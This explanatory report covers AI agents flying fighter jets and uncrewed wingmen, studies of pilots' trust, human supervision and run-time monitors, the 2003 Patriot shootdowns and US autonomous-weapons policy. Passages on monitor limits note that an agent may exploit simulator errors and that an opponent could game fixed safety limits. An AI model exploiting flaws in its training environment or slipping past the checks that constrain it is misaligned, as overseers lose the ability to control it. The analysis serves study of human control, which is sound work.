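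A few weeks before Kendall's flight, Valpiani pointed out that aircraft controlled by machine learning still had no route to flight certification, partly because people cannot easily follow the software's reasoning. The X-62A could fly because it was a test aircraft with a pilot ready to disconnect the agent. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DARPA intended to apply the lessons of ACE to a programme on fights between several aircraft with incomplete information, while the Air Force prepared standard F-16s as further testbeds.

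## 2024 to 2026: AI in standard fighters and uncrewed wingmen

The X-62A was a one-off research aircraft, so its flights could not show whether an AI agent would work in the fighters that squadrons fly. Saab and the defence start-up Helsing tested an agent in a Swedish Gripen E in 2025, and DARPA and the US Air Force followed in 2026 with modified F-16s. In both cases a pilot in the cockpit could take over. Meanwhile, the Air Force began buying uncrewed aircraft for pilots to direct from another cockpit, where they cannot take over just by grabbing the stick.

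### Centaur on the Gripen E

On 28 May 2025 a Gripen E flew over the Baltic Sea with Centaur, Helsing's AI agent. Saab (2025) announced in June that it had completed three such flights, in which Centaur controlled the aircraft for combat beyond visual range, where aircraft find each other with radar and other sensors and fire missiles from many miles away. Centaur has to choose where to fly and when to shoot with incomplete information, whereas the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials always received their opponent's exact position.

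Accounts differ on how much Centaur did. Saab says Centaur flew the manoeuvres and "cued the pilot to fire". Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says it issued fire commands, with a safety pilot aboard. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two tests used a simulator and that a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third.

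These versions can mostly be reconciled. Saab counts all three as flights, so the simulator probably supplied the opponents in the first two. In the third, Breaking Defense reports, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. The commands the pilot followed were probably cues to fire. If so, Centaur had more authority over the aircraft than over its weapons. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it flew at about level 7, where the computer acts and then reports, but handled weapons at level 5, where the computer needs the human's approval to act.

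Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, told Janes that Centaur went into "the actual Gripen E, not a test aircraft", but AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) calls the jet a trials aircraft. Segertoft's main point was that Centaur ran inside the fighter's own systems and not on a separate computer. The Gripen E reduces the risk of this by separating mission software from flight-critical functions. A fault in the agent should therefore not disable the flight controls, but the agent could still order a bad manoeuvre, which the controls would carry out.

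Saab has also tested its own agents on the Gripen E for about two years, AIN reported in November 2026. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that one of them controlled the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Peter Nilsson, who leads Saab's advanced programmes, said the agents were ready for operational deployment. He said the only delay was the time the Swedish air force and procurement agency needed to absorb them, which he thought could take months or a few years. Saab sells the aircraft and does not appear to have published how many engagements its agents flew, how many they won or how often a pilot took over.

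Saab can now train new versions much faster. AIN reports that Saab's new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older computers took to run it 1,200 times. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, some 3,700 times the experience that Heron's vice president claimed for Falco. That much practice should make an agent very good at the simulated fight, but it does not correct errors in the simulation, and the agent may learn to exploit them more thoroughly.

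### One switch between pilot and agent

The American project is VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model ("Viper" is a nickname for the F-16). Its engineers developed a kit that lets an AI agent operate a standard F-16's flight controls and sensors. DARPA (2026) says the kit leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged and the pilot moves between human and AI control with one switch. Because the core software is unchanged, engineers don't have to test it again, and pilots who take back control are flying an aircraft they already know.

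The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) describes a planned fleet of six such F-16s. An automatic throttle lets the agent control engine power, which Auto GCAS cannot do. The team also wants the hardware to keep the agent within the aircraft's limits. The pilot can start and stop particular algorithms in flight, so a pilot who dislikes how the agent does one task might be able to stop only that task.

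The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports that pilots made the first flights in June 2026 to check the modified aircraft, and that the first flight under AI control followed in July. According to Aerospace America, the pilot on the July flight took off, gave control to the AI agent and took it back to land.

The pilot's return to the controls for landing appears to have been planned. There is no public report of a pilot having to intervene because of an agent error, but officials do not appear to have published the number of AI-controlled flights or explicitly said that no pilot intervened.

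Test pilots have said little in public about trusting or overriding the agent. Tim Stevens, who flies for the project, called getting the aircraft into the air "a monumental milestone" and praised the hundreds of people who had worked on it. In those remarks he was discussing the aircraft's preparation, and he did not say how the agent flew or whether he ever felt like taking over.

The Air Force's account describes a test pilot flying alone. On the X-62A, two pilots shared the work of watching the aircraft and its agents. Flying alone is closer to squadron conditions, so it tests supervision more realistically, but nobody else is aboard to notice what the pilot misses.

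DARPA's description of disconnecting the AI with the "flip of a switch" also doesn't specify what state the aircraft will be in when the pilot regains control. Auto GCAS returns control after it has rolled the wings level and removed the immediate threat. A pilot who disconnects an AI agent because it is behaving alarmingly may receive an aircraft that is banked, diving and pulling hard. Because the pilot must then understand the situation before flying out of it, the limits on the agent matter more than the switch when the aircraft is close to the ground.

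### Real sensors and longer ranges

James Valpiani, who had commanded the Test Pilot School during the X-62A dogfights, was DARPA's programme manager for the first VENOM flights. He told Aerospace America that earlier agents had "perfect" information, whereas VENOM's agents would have to use the same sensors and communications as any other F-16, with the same gaps in their information.

*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a real T-38 trainer over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. Centaur had also tracked a real Gripen D with sensor data. VENOM differs by putting agents in a small fleet of ordinary fighters, where they have to cope with all the limits a squadron pilot faces.

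The VENOM aircraft will serve a DARPA programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), in which AI agents will follow much the same syllabus as a new pilot. They will start with dogfights, move on to single opponents at increasing distances, and then fight two against two and four against four. Valpiani said that a new pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four fights. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems already routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range. Most of the new difficulty therefore lies in the longer ranges and larger groups.

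A supervising pilot has more time to intervene at longer range. In the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes, the jets closed at 1,760 feet a second. At that speed, two jets 40 nautical miles apart would take 138 seconds to meet, and a pilot could easily stop the agent during most of that time.

Knowing when to stop the agent is harder. A pilot can see a close pass going wrong, but if the agent turns away from an enemy 30 miles off, it may have made a mistake or it may be evading a missile the pilot has not noticed. The pilot could spend much of the two minutes trying to work out which. An override gives little protection if the pilot cannot recognise an error. Valpiani acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far pilots can trust it.

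### Uncrewed aircraft under a pilot's direction

When AIR ends, DARPA plans to pass its agents to the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) programme. CCAs are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters under a pilot's direction. The agents may then fly without the safety pilot who could previously switch them off from the cockpit.

CCAs moved from prototypes to production during 2026. In June the Air Force awarded production contracts to both competing manufacturers, General Atomics and Anduril, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*. By the end of July, Anduril's first Ohio-built Fury had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its FQ-42A, according to *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026). The Air Force now plans a fleet of at least 500 by 2032,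 more than it had planned earlier, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). In a test reported on 2 December, General Atomics' aircraft launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

The Air Force is buying CCAs separately from the software that flies their missions. Ryan (2026) reports in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* that it has selected six companies to supply the software. Two CCAs that look the same could therefore behave differently, so a pilot might need to know whose software each one is running, and which version, before deciding how much to rely on it.

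Pilots are meant to give CCAs high-level orders rather than fly them by remote control. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, cite an Air Force advisory board that described CCAs as carrying out such orders by themselves. In the study's simulated missions, the pilot used a cockpit tablet to send four CCAs to search for enemy air defences. The CCAs combined their sensor data and gave each possible target a confidence score. A score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. As with Centaur, the machine controlled the flying but a person decided what to attack.

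That arrangement was used in one experiment. The Air Force does not appear to have published a full list of the CCA actions that will need a pilot's approval, or explained how a pilot would cancel an order. Cancelling depends on a working data link, which an enemy would try to jam. A CCA flying at 250 metres a second travels 2.5 km during a ten-second loss of contact, so its behaviour when the link fails may matter more than how quickly the pilot reacts.

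The pilot of a VENOM F-16 would die in a crash that the agent caused. A pilot directing a CCA is not aboard it, but depends on it to find threats, may be held responsible for what it attacks, and could collide with it. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* reports that a US Marine Corps officer said keeping CCA-type drones from hitting the crewed aircraft they fly with remained a challenge.

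### One unreliable drone among four

A pilot who directs several drones has to decide how far to trust each one. If one makes a mistake, the pilot may start to distrust them all, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. Earlier evidence for it came from laboratory tasks. Joseph Lyons, who had also studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, tested it with four colleagues on fighter pilots, and PsyPost described the results in February 2024. The paper is *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*

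Thirteen current and former fighter pilots flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each scenario, they watched four CCAs for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one CCA to attack a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable CCA, and in the other two all four CCAs worked perfectly.

An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones beside it. The researchers had also given some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, expecting this to help pilots tell them apart, but it had no clear effect. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported a lower workload, but trust may not be the reason, since pilots are likely to trust a drone that works well and also need to watch it less.

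With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A comparison within a group of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. The result makes a very large drop in trust unlikely, at least among experienced pilots in a simulator. Lyons told PsyPost that other researchers needed to repeat the study with other groups.

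It is also unclear whether pilots should distrust only the drone that made an error. The other drones are probably fine if the cause was a damaged sensor, but if it was software that all four share, they may well make the same mistake in the same situation, and a pilot who still trusts them is relying on them too much. Pilots therefore need to know which faults the drones share to judge how far to trust the group. F-16 pilots tended to blame faults in Auto GCAS on hardware, so they might make the same assumption about a CCA.

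### Scoring trust during a mission

Scielzo and Lin ran an experiment with sometimes-wrong advice to check a measure of trust called the Continuous Online Numerical Score. They work for CAE, a simulator company that paid for the study. Participants rate their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, and a button on the tablet blinks if they don't answer for 45 seconds.

Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator. Each mission contained five radar signals, which could come from real air defences or decoys. After attacking or dismissing a signal, the participant learned whether the choice was right. Two missions added to the workload by having some fishing boats turn hostile.

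Average trust was 3.82 in the missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in those with mostly bad advice. Participants also followed the advice less often when it was mostly bad, so they evidently did not trust the system blindly. But frequent feedback made the system's mistakes easy to notice, whereas a pilot in a real attack may not learn for hours, or ever, whether a target was a decoy.

Early advice seemed to affect trust more than later advice. In one mission the first three recommendations were wrong and the last two right (40 per cent good), and in another the first three were right and the last two wrong (60 per cent good). Participants trusted the system significantly more in the second mission than in the first, but not significantly less than in a mission where all the advice was good. If trust had depended only on the share of good advice, it should have differed more between the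 60 and 100 per cent missions than between the 40 and 60 per cent missions.

This would be worrying in combat, where a system that works well at first may start to fail when the enemy changes tactics or jams a sensor. However, the paper's table and text give different orders of good and bad advice for two of the four missions. The results make much more sense if the text is right, but repeating the experiment would be reassuring.

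The running score was less useful for predicting what people did, with no significant correlation with how often participants followed the advice or how accurately they identified targets. Answers to a questionnaire after each mission correlated more strongly with following the advice, at 0.48, but that still leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained (0.48² is 0.23). Participants who have just seen the results may also adjust their answers to match them.

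Heart rate was harder to use. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristband, and the experimenters lost more data by mistake, leaving usable heart data only for the pilots. Their heart rate changed slightly around the moments when they learned whether they had been right, but surprise, relief or disappointment could explain this as easily as a change in trust.

The pilots in this study were more inclined to trust technology than the non-pilots, scoring 3.96 against 3.58 on a five-point scale, even though they were older, at about 50 on average against about 33. Many Auto GCAS test pilots had expected a younger generation raised on computers to trust automation more. The study can't separate the effect of age from that of profession, but it gives a reason to doubt that age alone explains distrust.

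### Choosing between a human and an AI

French researchers Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) examined whom aircrew would believe if a human and an AI disagreed. Their study, *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, tested 37 student military pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46. The task was close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops and a mistake can kill those troops.

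On each trial, the participant saw two satellite images of different places that both fitted the target's description. One came from a soldier on the ground who guides aircraft to targets, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A label gave each source's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. The participant had five seconds to choose an image. Everyone completed 64 trials, four for each combination of labels.

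| Source with the higher stated reliability | Students who chose the human | Operational aircrew who chose the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| AI | 37% | 28% |

The figures are average shares of each participant's choices. Both groups mostly followed the more reliable source, and the operational aircrew did so more consistently. When the labels were equal, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human. The students also tended to prefer the human, but their preference fell just short of statistical significance, as did the difference between the groups.

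Marchand and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the operational aircrew. Some earlier research suggested that older and more experienced people are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice without checking it properly. These aircrew had experience of close air support and may have chosen the kind of partner they knew. They may also have felt that a soldier near the target could understand the situation or answer for a mistake in a way that a drone could not. The experiment did not test these explanations.

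Preferring the human costs nothing when the two sources are equally reliable, but it is expensive when the AI is better. Take a trial in which the AI's label says 90 per cent and the human's 50 per cent, and assume that their errors are independent and that exactly one image is right. The AI's image is then correct with probability

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Operational aircrew chose the AI 72 per cent of the time, on average, when it was more reliable. Someone who chose it at that rate would be right only 68 per cent of the time (0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1) on a trial where always choosing the AI would be right 90 per cent of the time. The real loss on such a trial was probably smaller, since participants followed the AI more often when its advantage was large.

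Participants never learned whether they had chosen correctly, so the study measured their trust before experience, based only on the labels and their existing opinions. Pilots in a squadron would have no dependable reliability figure beside each piece of advice and would learn from results and colleagues' stories. Their preference for humans might fade as they saw a good AI succeed, or it might last because they seldom chose the AI and so seldom saw it succeed.

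### An adviser that pilots could ignore

*Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)* (Donnot, Hauret and colleagues, 2022), a smaller French study, measured trust by what pilots did. Four experienced pilots flew a bombing mission in a Mirage 2000 simulator with PathOptim, software that proposed routes around enemy air defences. They could choose a safe route, a fast one or a compromise. New threats appeared during the flight, and PathOptim accounted for them only after the pilot refreshed it.

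The researchers counted trust as well calibrated when a pilot used PathOptim when it could help. They counted under-trust when it could have helped but the pilot did not consult it, or asked for a route and then did not follow it. They counted over-trust when a pilot carried on without a needed refresh, or consulted the software about soldiers with rocket launchers, a threat the pilots had been told it could not handle.

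All four pilots hit the target and survived. They followed PathOptim's routes for 62 to 73 per cent of their flying time, but the share of events in which their trust was well calibrated ranged from 33 to 82 per cent. How much pilots use a system is therefore a poor measure of how well they judge when to use it, and so is a record of how often they leave Auto GCAS switched on.

The range is partly due to small samples. Each pilot produced only 6 to 13 events, so one decision could change a pilot's score by as much as 17 percentage points. Sorting the events into categories also requires some guesswork about pilots' reasons. A pilot who fails to refresh the route may trust the old one too much, or may be too busy with an enemy fighter to touch the screen.

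The study's practical recommendation is more convincing than its percentages. Donnot and colleagues say an aid should show when its advice holds, such as how far the pilot can stray from the route or how late the aircraft can be before the route stops being the best one. This would help a pilot notice when good advice has gone out of date, which a general reliability score would not do.

### Flying together and asking why

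Aircrew who expect to work with uncrewed aircraft want predictable behavior and an explanation of the aircraft's decisions, in addition to a reliability figure. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot and tactics instructor, told TWZ that a pilot's wings signal trust because they show that the wearer has completed known training and will behave predictably. Jbeily wanted the same assurance from a drone, and a thorough debrief about "why did you do this or why did you do ...". According to a separate U.S. Naval Institute essay, aircrew trust each other and their aircraft because they assess both continuously.

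Jbeily accepted that much of the training would use simulation, since the drones may operate hundreds of miles from the pilot. But he thought pilots also needed some live flying, just as Navy pilots fire missiles on test ranges so that they are comfortable using them in war. This fits the experience with Auto GCAS, which test pilots trusted more as they used the real system and squadron pilots learned about from recordings of real saves.

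Pilots can learn a drone's usual behaviour by flying with it, but this is a poor way to discover its rare mistakes. If an agent makes a particular dangerous error on one flight in 100, a pilot needs about 300 flights with it to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. At one joint flight a week, that would take almost six years. Squadrons would have to pool their experience, and engineers would have to search for such errors in simulation.

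After an error, debriefing an agent could be better in some ways than debriefing a pilot. A pilot's memory of a fight is incomplete, and high g can make it worse, but a computer can record everything the agent received and every command it gave. Engineers can also replay the moment with one thing changed. If the agent turned away from a target, for example, they can remove a second enemy from the data and see whether the agent still turns away. Replays need care, because Pope and colleagues found that tiny numerical differences between processors could turn a win into a loss.

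Such a replay partly explains why the agent acted, because it shows what would have changed the decision. It does not show what the agent was trying to achieve, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning may have no plan that a person could read. Human wingmen sometimes give wrong reasons for their own actions, but their leader can ask further questions and judge whether they have understood the lesson. AIN reports that Saab is developing language models that it can combine with agents trained by reinforcement learning. A language model could produce fluent answers to a pilot's questions, but those answers might not describe what made the agent turn, so engineers would still have to check them against replays.

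A debrief is also supposed to change what happens on the next flight. A human wingman normally remembers the conversation and otherwise flies as before. Engineers have to correct a trained agent by retraining it or adding a rule, and retraining can alter its behaviour in situations that nobody discussed. Every aircraft that runs the new version then gets both the correction and any new fault.

This puts two of Jbeily's wishes in tension, because the more often an agent learns from its debriefs, the less a pilot can count on it to behave as it did last month. Saab wants faster training so that it can keep improving its agents. A squadron could limit the problem by keeping one version for a fixed period, testing each new version on situations from earlier debriefs before it flies, and telling pilots what has changed.

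## Human supervision when seconds count: rules and arguments

A squadron can keep an agent's software unchanged and debrief its decisions between flights, but in the air a supervisor may have only a second or two to notice a mistake, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. An alert pilot who already understands the situation needs 2 seconds to begin a recovery. Reaching that understanding can take much longer, especially if the agent may have detected something that the supervisor has not.

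### Four arrangements and the time each needs

Hobbs and Li match the human's role to the pace of decisions. When there is plenty of time between decisions, as in route planning, they would keep a human in the loop to approve every action. When human decisions may be too slow, they suggest putting the human on the loop, to supervise and guide the system while it acts. A system that cannot communicate regularly with an operator may have to act with the human out of the loop.

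Approval quickly becomes impractical as the pace rises. If n aircraft each request a decision every T seconds, and the pilot needs t seconds to consider each request, the requests take up a fraction of the pilot's time equal to

n × t / T

Suppose a pilot directs four CCAs, each of which requests a decision every 20 seconds, and a proper decision takes 10 seconds. The pilot would then have 40 seconds of decisions to make every 20 seconds, even if the pilot weren't also flying an aircraft. Some requests would go unanswered, or the pilot would approve them without thinking.

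A veto takes as much thought as an approval, but the system waits if an approval is late and has already acted if a veto is late. Decisions that come too fast for approval may also come too fast for a veto, which is a difficulty for Hobbs and Li's scheme. At that pace, a supervisor on the loop can stop the system from continuing but can't stop its next action. In the last second of one of the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes, for example, a safety pilot could no longer veto a manoeuvre but could still refuse the next pass.

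People can set limits before a fight on where the system may operate, for how long, how close it may come to other aircraft and what it may attack. They can spend days on these choices, and the limits take none of their time during the fight. But people have to predict the situation, and their prediction becomes less reliable the longer the system runs without new instructions.

Auto GCAS is an example of a fourth arrangement, in which automation overrides the human at a boundary that engineers have tested. It acts only when the pilot has almost no time left to react, so it does not require a response from the pilot.

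| Arrangement | When people have to think | What happens if they are late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every action | Before each action | The system waits |
| Veto | In the time before the action takes effect | The system goes ahead |
| Limits set in advance | Hours or days before the mission | The system follows limits that may no longer suit the situation |
| Automation that overrules the human | During design and testing | The automation acts for them |

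### A machine that supervises the pilot

In Auto GCAS, a simple program that engineers fully understand monitors the pilot. The usual assumption in discussions of military AI is the reverse, that a person monitors a machine whose reasoning is hard to follow.

Pilots came to accept this arrangement, but that is weak evidence that they should accept an AI agent that fights. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. Similarly, the success of one kind of system does not always mean that another will succeed.

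Auto GCAS has one goal in any emergency, and its designers decided in advance how to rank that goal against the mission. A combat agent has to weigh its own survival against its leader's, and the target's importance against the missiles it will need later, and two good pilots might weigh these differently. Engineers could measure in seconds how premature a fly-up was because pilots broadly agreed on when a recovery was too early, but they have no comparable unit for abandoning an attack too soon.

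The two systems also depend on different kinds of data. A terrain map can be wrong, but its errors are not deliberate, whereas an enemy will jam sensors, send out decoys and look for situations that the agent handles badly. The agent's error rate in testing may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate in war. Pilots can also judge a fly-up almost at once, but they may never find out whether an agent was right to fire at a distant target.

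Auto GCAS and a combat agent also differ in who bears the risk of an error. The pilot of an F-16 bears most of the risk if Auto GCAS makes a mistake, and can switch it off. If a combat agent attacks the wrong aircraft, the people who die never agreed to rely on it and had no way to turn it off.

A more basic difference is that Auto GCAS can fail fairly harmlessly by doing nothing and leaving the pilot to fly, whereas a combat agent that holds fire when in doubt may let an enemy missile reach the people it was protecting. The agent's designers can't simply put "do no harm" first, because both acting and waiting can cause harm.

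### What fixed limits can and cannot check

One reply is to let the agent fly in the pilot's place while a simple monitor supervises it. Hobbs and Li think this approach, called run time assurance, is the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave. The X-62A's safety trips and the limits planned for VENOM apply the same idea.

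From the aircraft's present position, speed and attitude, the monitor predicts the state that the agent's proposed command would produce a moment later. It passes the command if a known escape manoeuvre, begun from that predicted state, would keep the aircraft in states that count as safe. Otherwise it flies the escape. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the escape and the prediction, but not the agent.

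This restores much of what made Auto GCAS acceptable. The monitor has one goal, a familiar manoeuvre and an error that engineers can measure. People also have time to do their job, since they choose S before the flight.

A monitor also helps with certification because it is always ready to step in, unlike a human supervisor who has been managing a battle. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) write that some aviation safety rules imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input, which is hard to guarantee for software that learns. Certification also still relies on a human to handle whatever the tests did not cover. They doubt that this will work for autonomous systems, because a person cannot take over all of a machine's work when it fails. They cite a review of earlier studies in which performance fell most after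 a failure when the automation had been doing the most work.

A monitor can enforce only what it can measure, such as height, separation and whether an aircraft has left its assigned area. It cannot check whether a target is hostile without information from another source.

Suppose that engineers allow the agent to fire only if its classifier gives at least a 95 per cent chance that the target is hostile. The rule is fixed, but the number comes from the learned software that the rule is supposed to check. If half the aircraft in the training data were hostile, a score of 95 per cent means that the evidence favours "hostile" by 19 to 1. Where only one aircraft in 100 is hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of

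19 / (19 + 99) ≈ 0.16

or 16 per cent. The monitor would still pass the shot.

A monitor that enforces fixed limits also cannot detect a bad choice that stays within them. An agent could leave the pilot it was meant to protect without flying too low or too close to anyone. An opponent who learns the limits might exploit them, for example by diving below the height at which the monitor makes the agent break off. Commanders could relax the limits in war, but the agent's earlier safety record would then be less relevant.

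### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Ground-based air defence provides the clearest case of people failing to correct a weapon in time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

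The battery's crew saw the Tornado on their display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently heading towards them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They then fired in what they believed was self-defence.

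The crew had a minute, which is long by the standards of a dogfight, but they could learn little in that time. Their own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they relied on a radio link through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic. The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile as too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system more than spotting false alarms.

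The crew approved the shot, so this was a failure with a human in the loop. Suppose that the machine mislabels a friendly aircraft with probability e, and that the human catches a share c of those mistakes. The chance of firing on a friendly aircraft is then

e × (1 − c)

If the human sees little besides the machine's label, c is close to zero, and approval adds delay but little safety. Raising c requires independent information, such as a flight plan or a second radar, and enough time to use it.

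Waiting to fire might still have helped, since the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed the crew while they waited.

In the second shootdown, the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to order a shot. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. The people who could have vetoed the shot did not realise they needed to.

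In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the batteries had successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles, in airspace where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is an error rate below 0.005 per cent. But if Patriot engaged only those nine missiles and two aircraft, 18 per cent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. The same base-rate problem caused many of the false alarms in earlier ground warning systems, but here the response to a false alarm was to launch a missile.

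The task force criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. Telling crews to be more sceptical would not have given them new information.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). It hardly concerns Auto GCAS, because collision avoidance is not a weapon, but it matters a great deal for an AI agent that may fire.

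Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An agent such as Centaur, which flies the aircraft but cues the pilot to fire, would therefore probably not meet that definition. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the definition should also cover software that fuses sensor data and selects targets. That might include the CCA software that recommends a target and gives it a confidence score.

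The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The revision did not change that. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on development.

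In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that the right level of judgement could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. On this reading, a commander who decides where, when and why to use a weapon may exercise enough judgement even if the weapon then picks the individual target.

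The directive does impose limits in advance. A weapon must finish an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Operators need clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off, which would address part of what went wrong with the F/A-18. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

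One exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that an operator supervises the weapons and they select only "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people. A system like Patriot would probably qualify when defending a base against missiles. But the Tornado's crew died because the software misclassified their aircraft as such a target, so the exemption's safety depends on correct classification. An AI fighter that chose and attacked enemy aircraft by itself would presumably still need the review, except perhaps when it was only defending against incoming missiles.

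A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or expected opponents have changed so much that the original approval no longer covers it. This rule is hard to apply to agents that engineers retrain often, because the directive's review policy sets no numerical threshold for these changes.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide. A July article in Just Security urged officials to use the update to tighten definitions, because people often confuse supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

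The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition gives no time limit, so either stopping an agent before it fires or grounding it after a bad flight would seem to satisfy it, although only the first would help the people in danger.

Congress may put some of these rules into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a June bill, would make it policy to use autonomy as much as practicable and add planning and oversight rules for buying autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved similar rules.

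### The dispute over human control

Some officials see human approval mainly as a delay. Frank Kendall argued in December 2023 that a force that waits for a person to make each decision will lose to one that doesn't, though he accepted that people could supervise. His argument is strong when a missile is seconds away, and the exemption for defensive weapons already reflects it. It is weaker when fighters detect each other 40 nautical miles apart, two minutes before they meet, because a pilot can approve a shot in that time if the aircraft supplies the information needed to judge it. The need for speed in one phase of a fight doesn't justify removing human approval from every phase.

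Critics of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", which generally means that a person has enough understanding and time to make a real decision about each attack, or at least about a closely limited set of attacks. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want a treaty that requires it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a related concern from witnesses at a Washington hearing in September 2026, that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them. The demand is strongest where mistakes harm people outside the aircraft. But requiring someone to press a button would not satisfy it, because the Tornado's loss shows that approval offers little protection when the crew giving it cannot check the machine's classification.

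In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues for human judgement using a mistake of his own. During a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but that a person must still decide, because a machine calculates probabilities without understanding intent or context.

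His story shows that experienced people can err badly when all their information supports the same wrong conclusion. It is therefore a stronger argument for better information than for human decisions, although Ramos could take responsibility at once. He also limits his claim to close combat on the ground and allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or in structured airspace, where he expects objects to be easier to tell apart. The Patriot cases suggest that he concedes too much. The air over Kuwait contained far fewer distractions than a city street, yet a faulty transponder and broad software criteria were enough to make a returning aircraft appear as a missile on the display.

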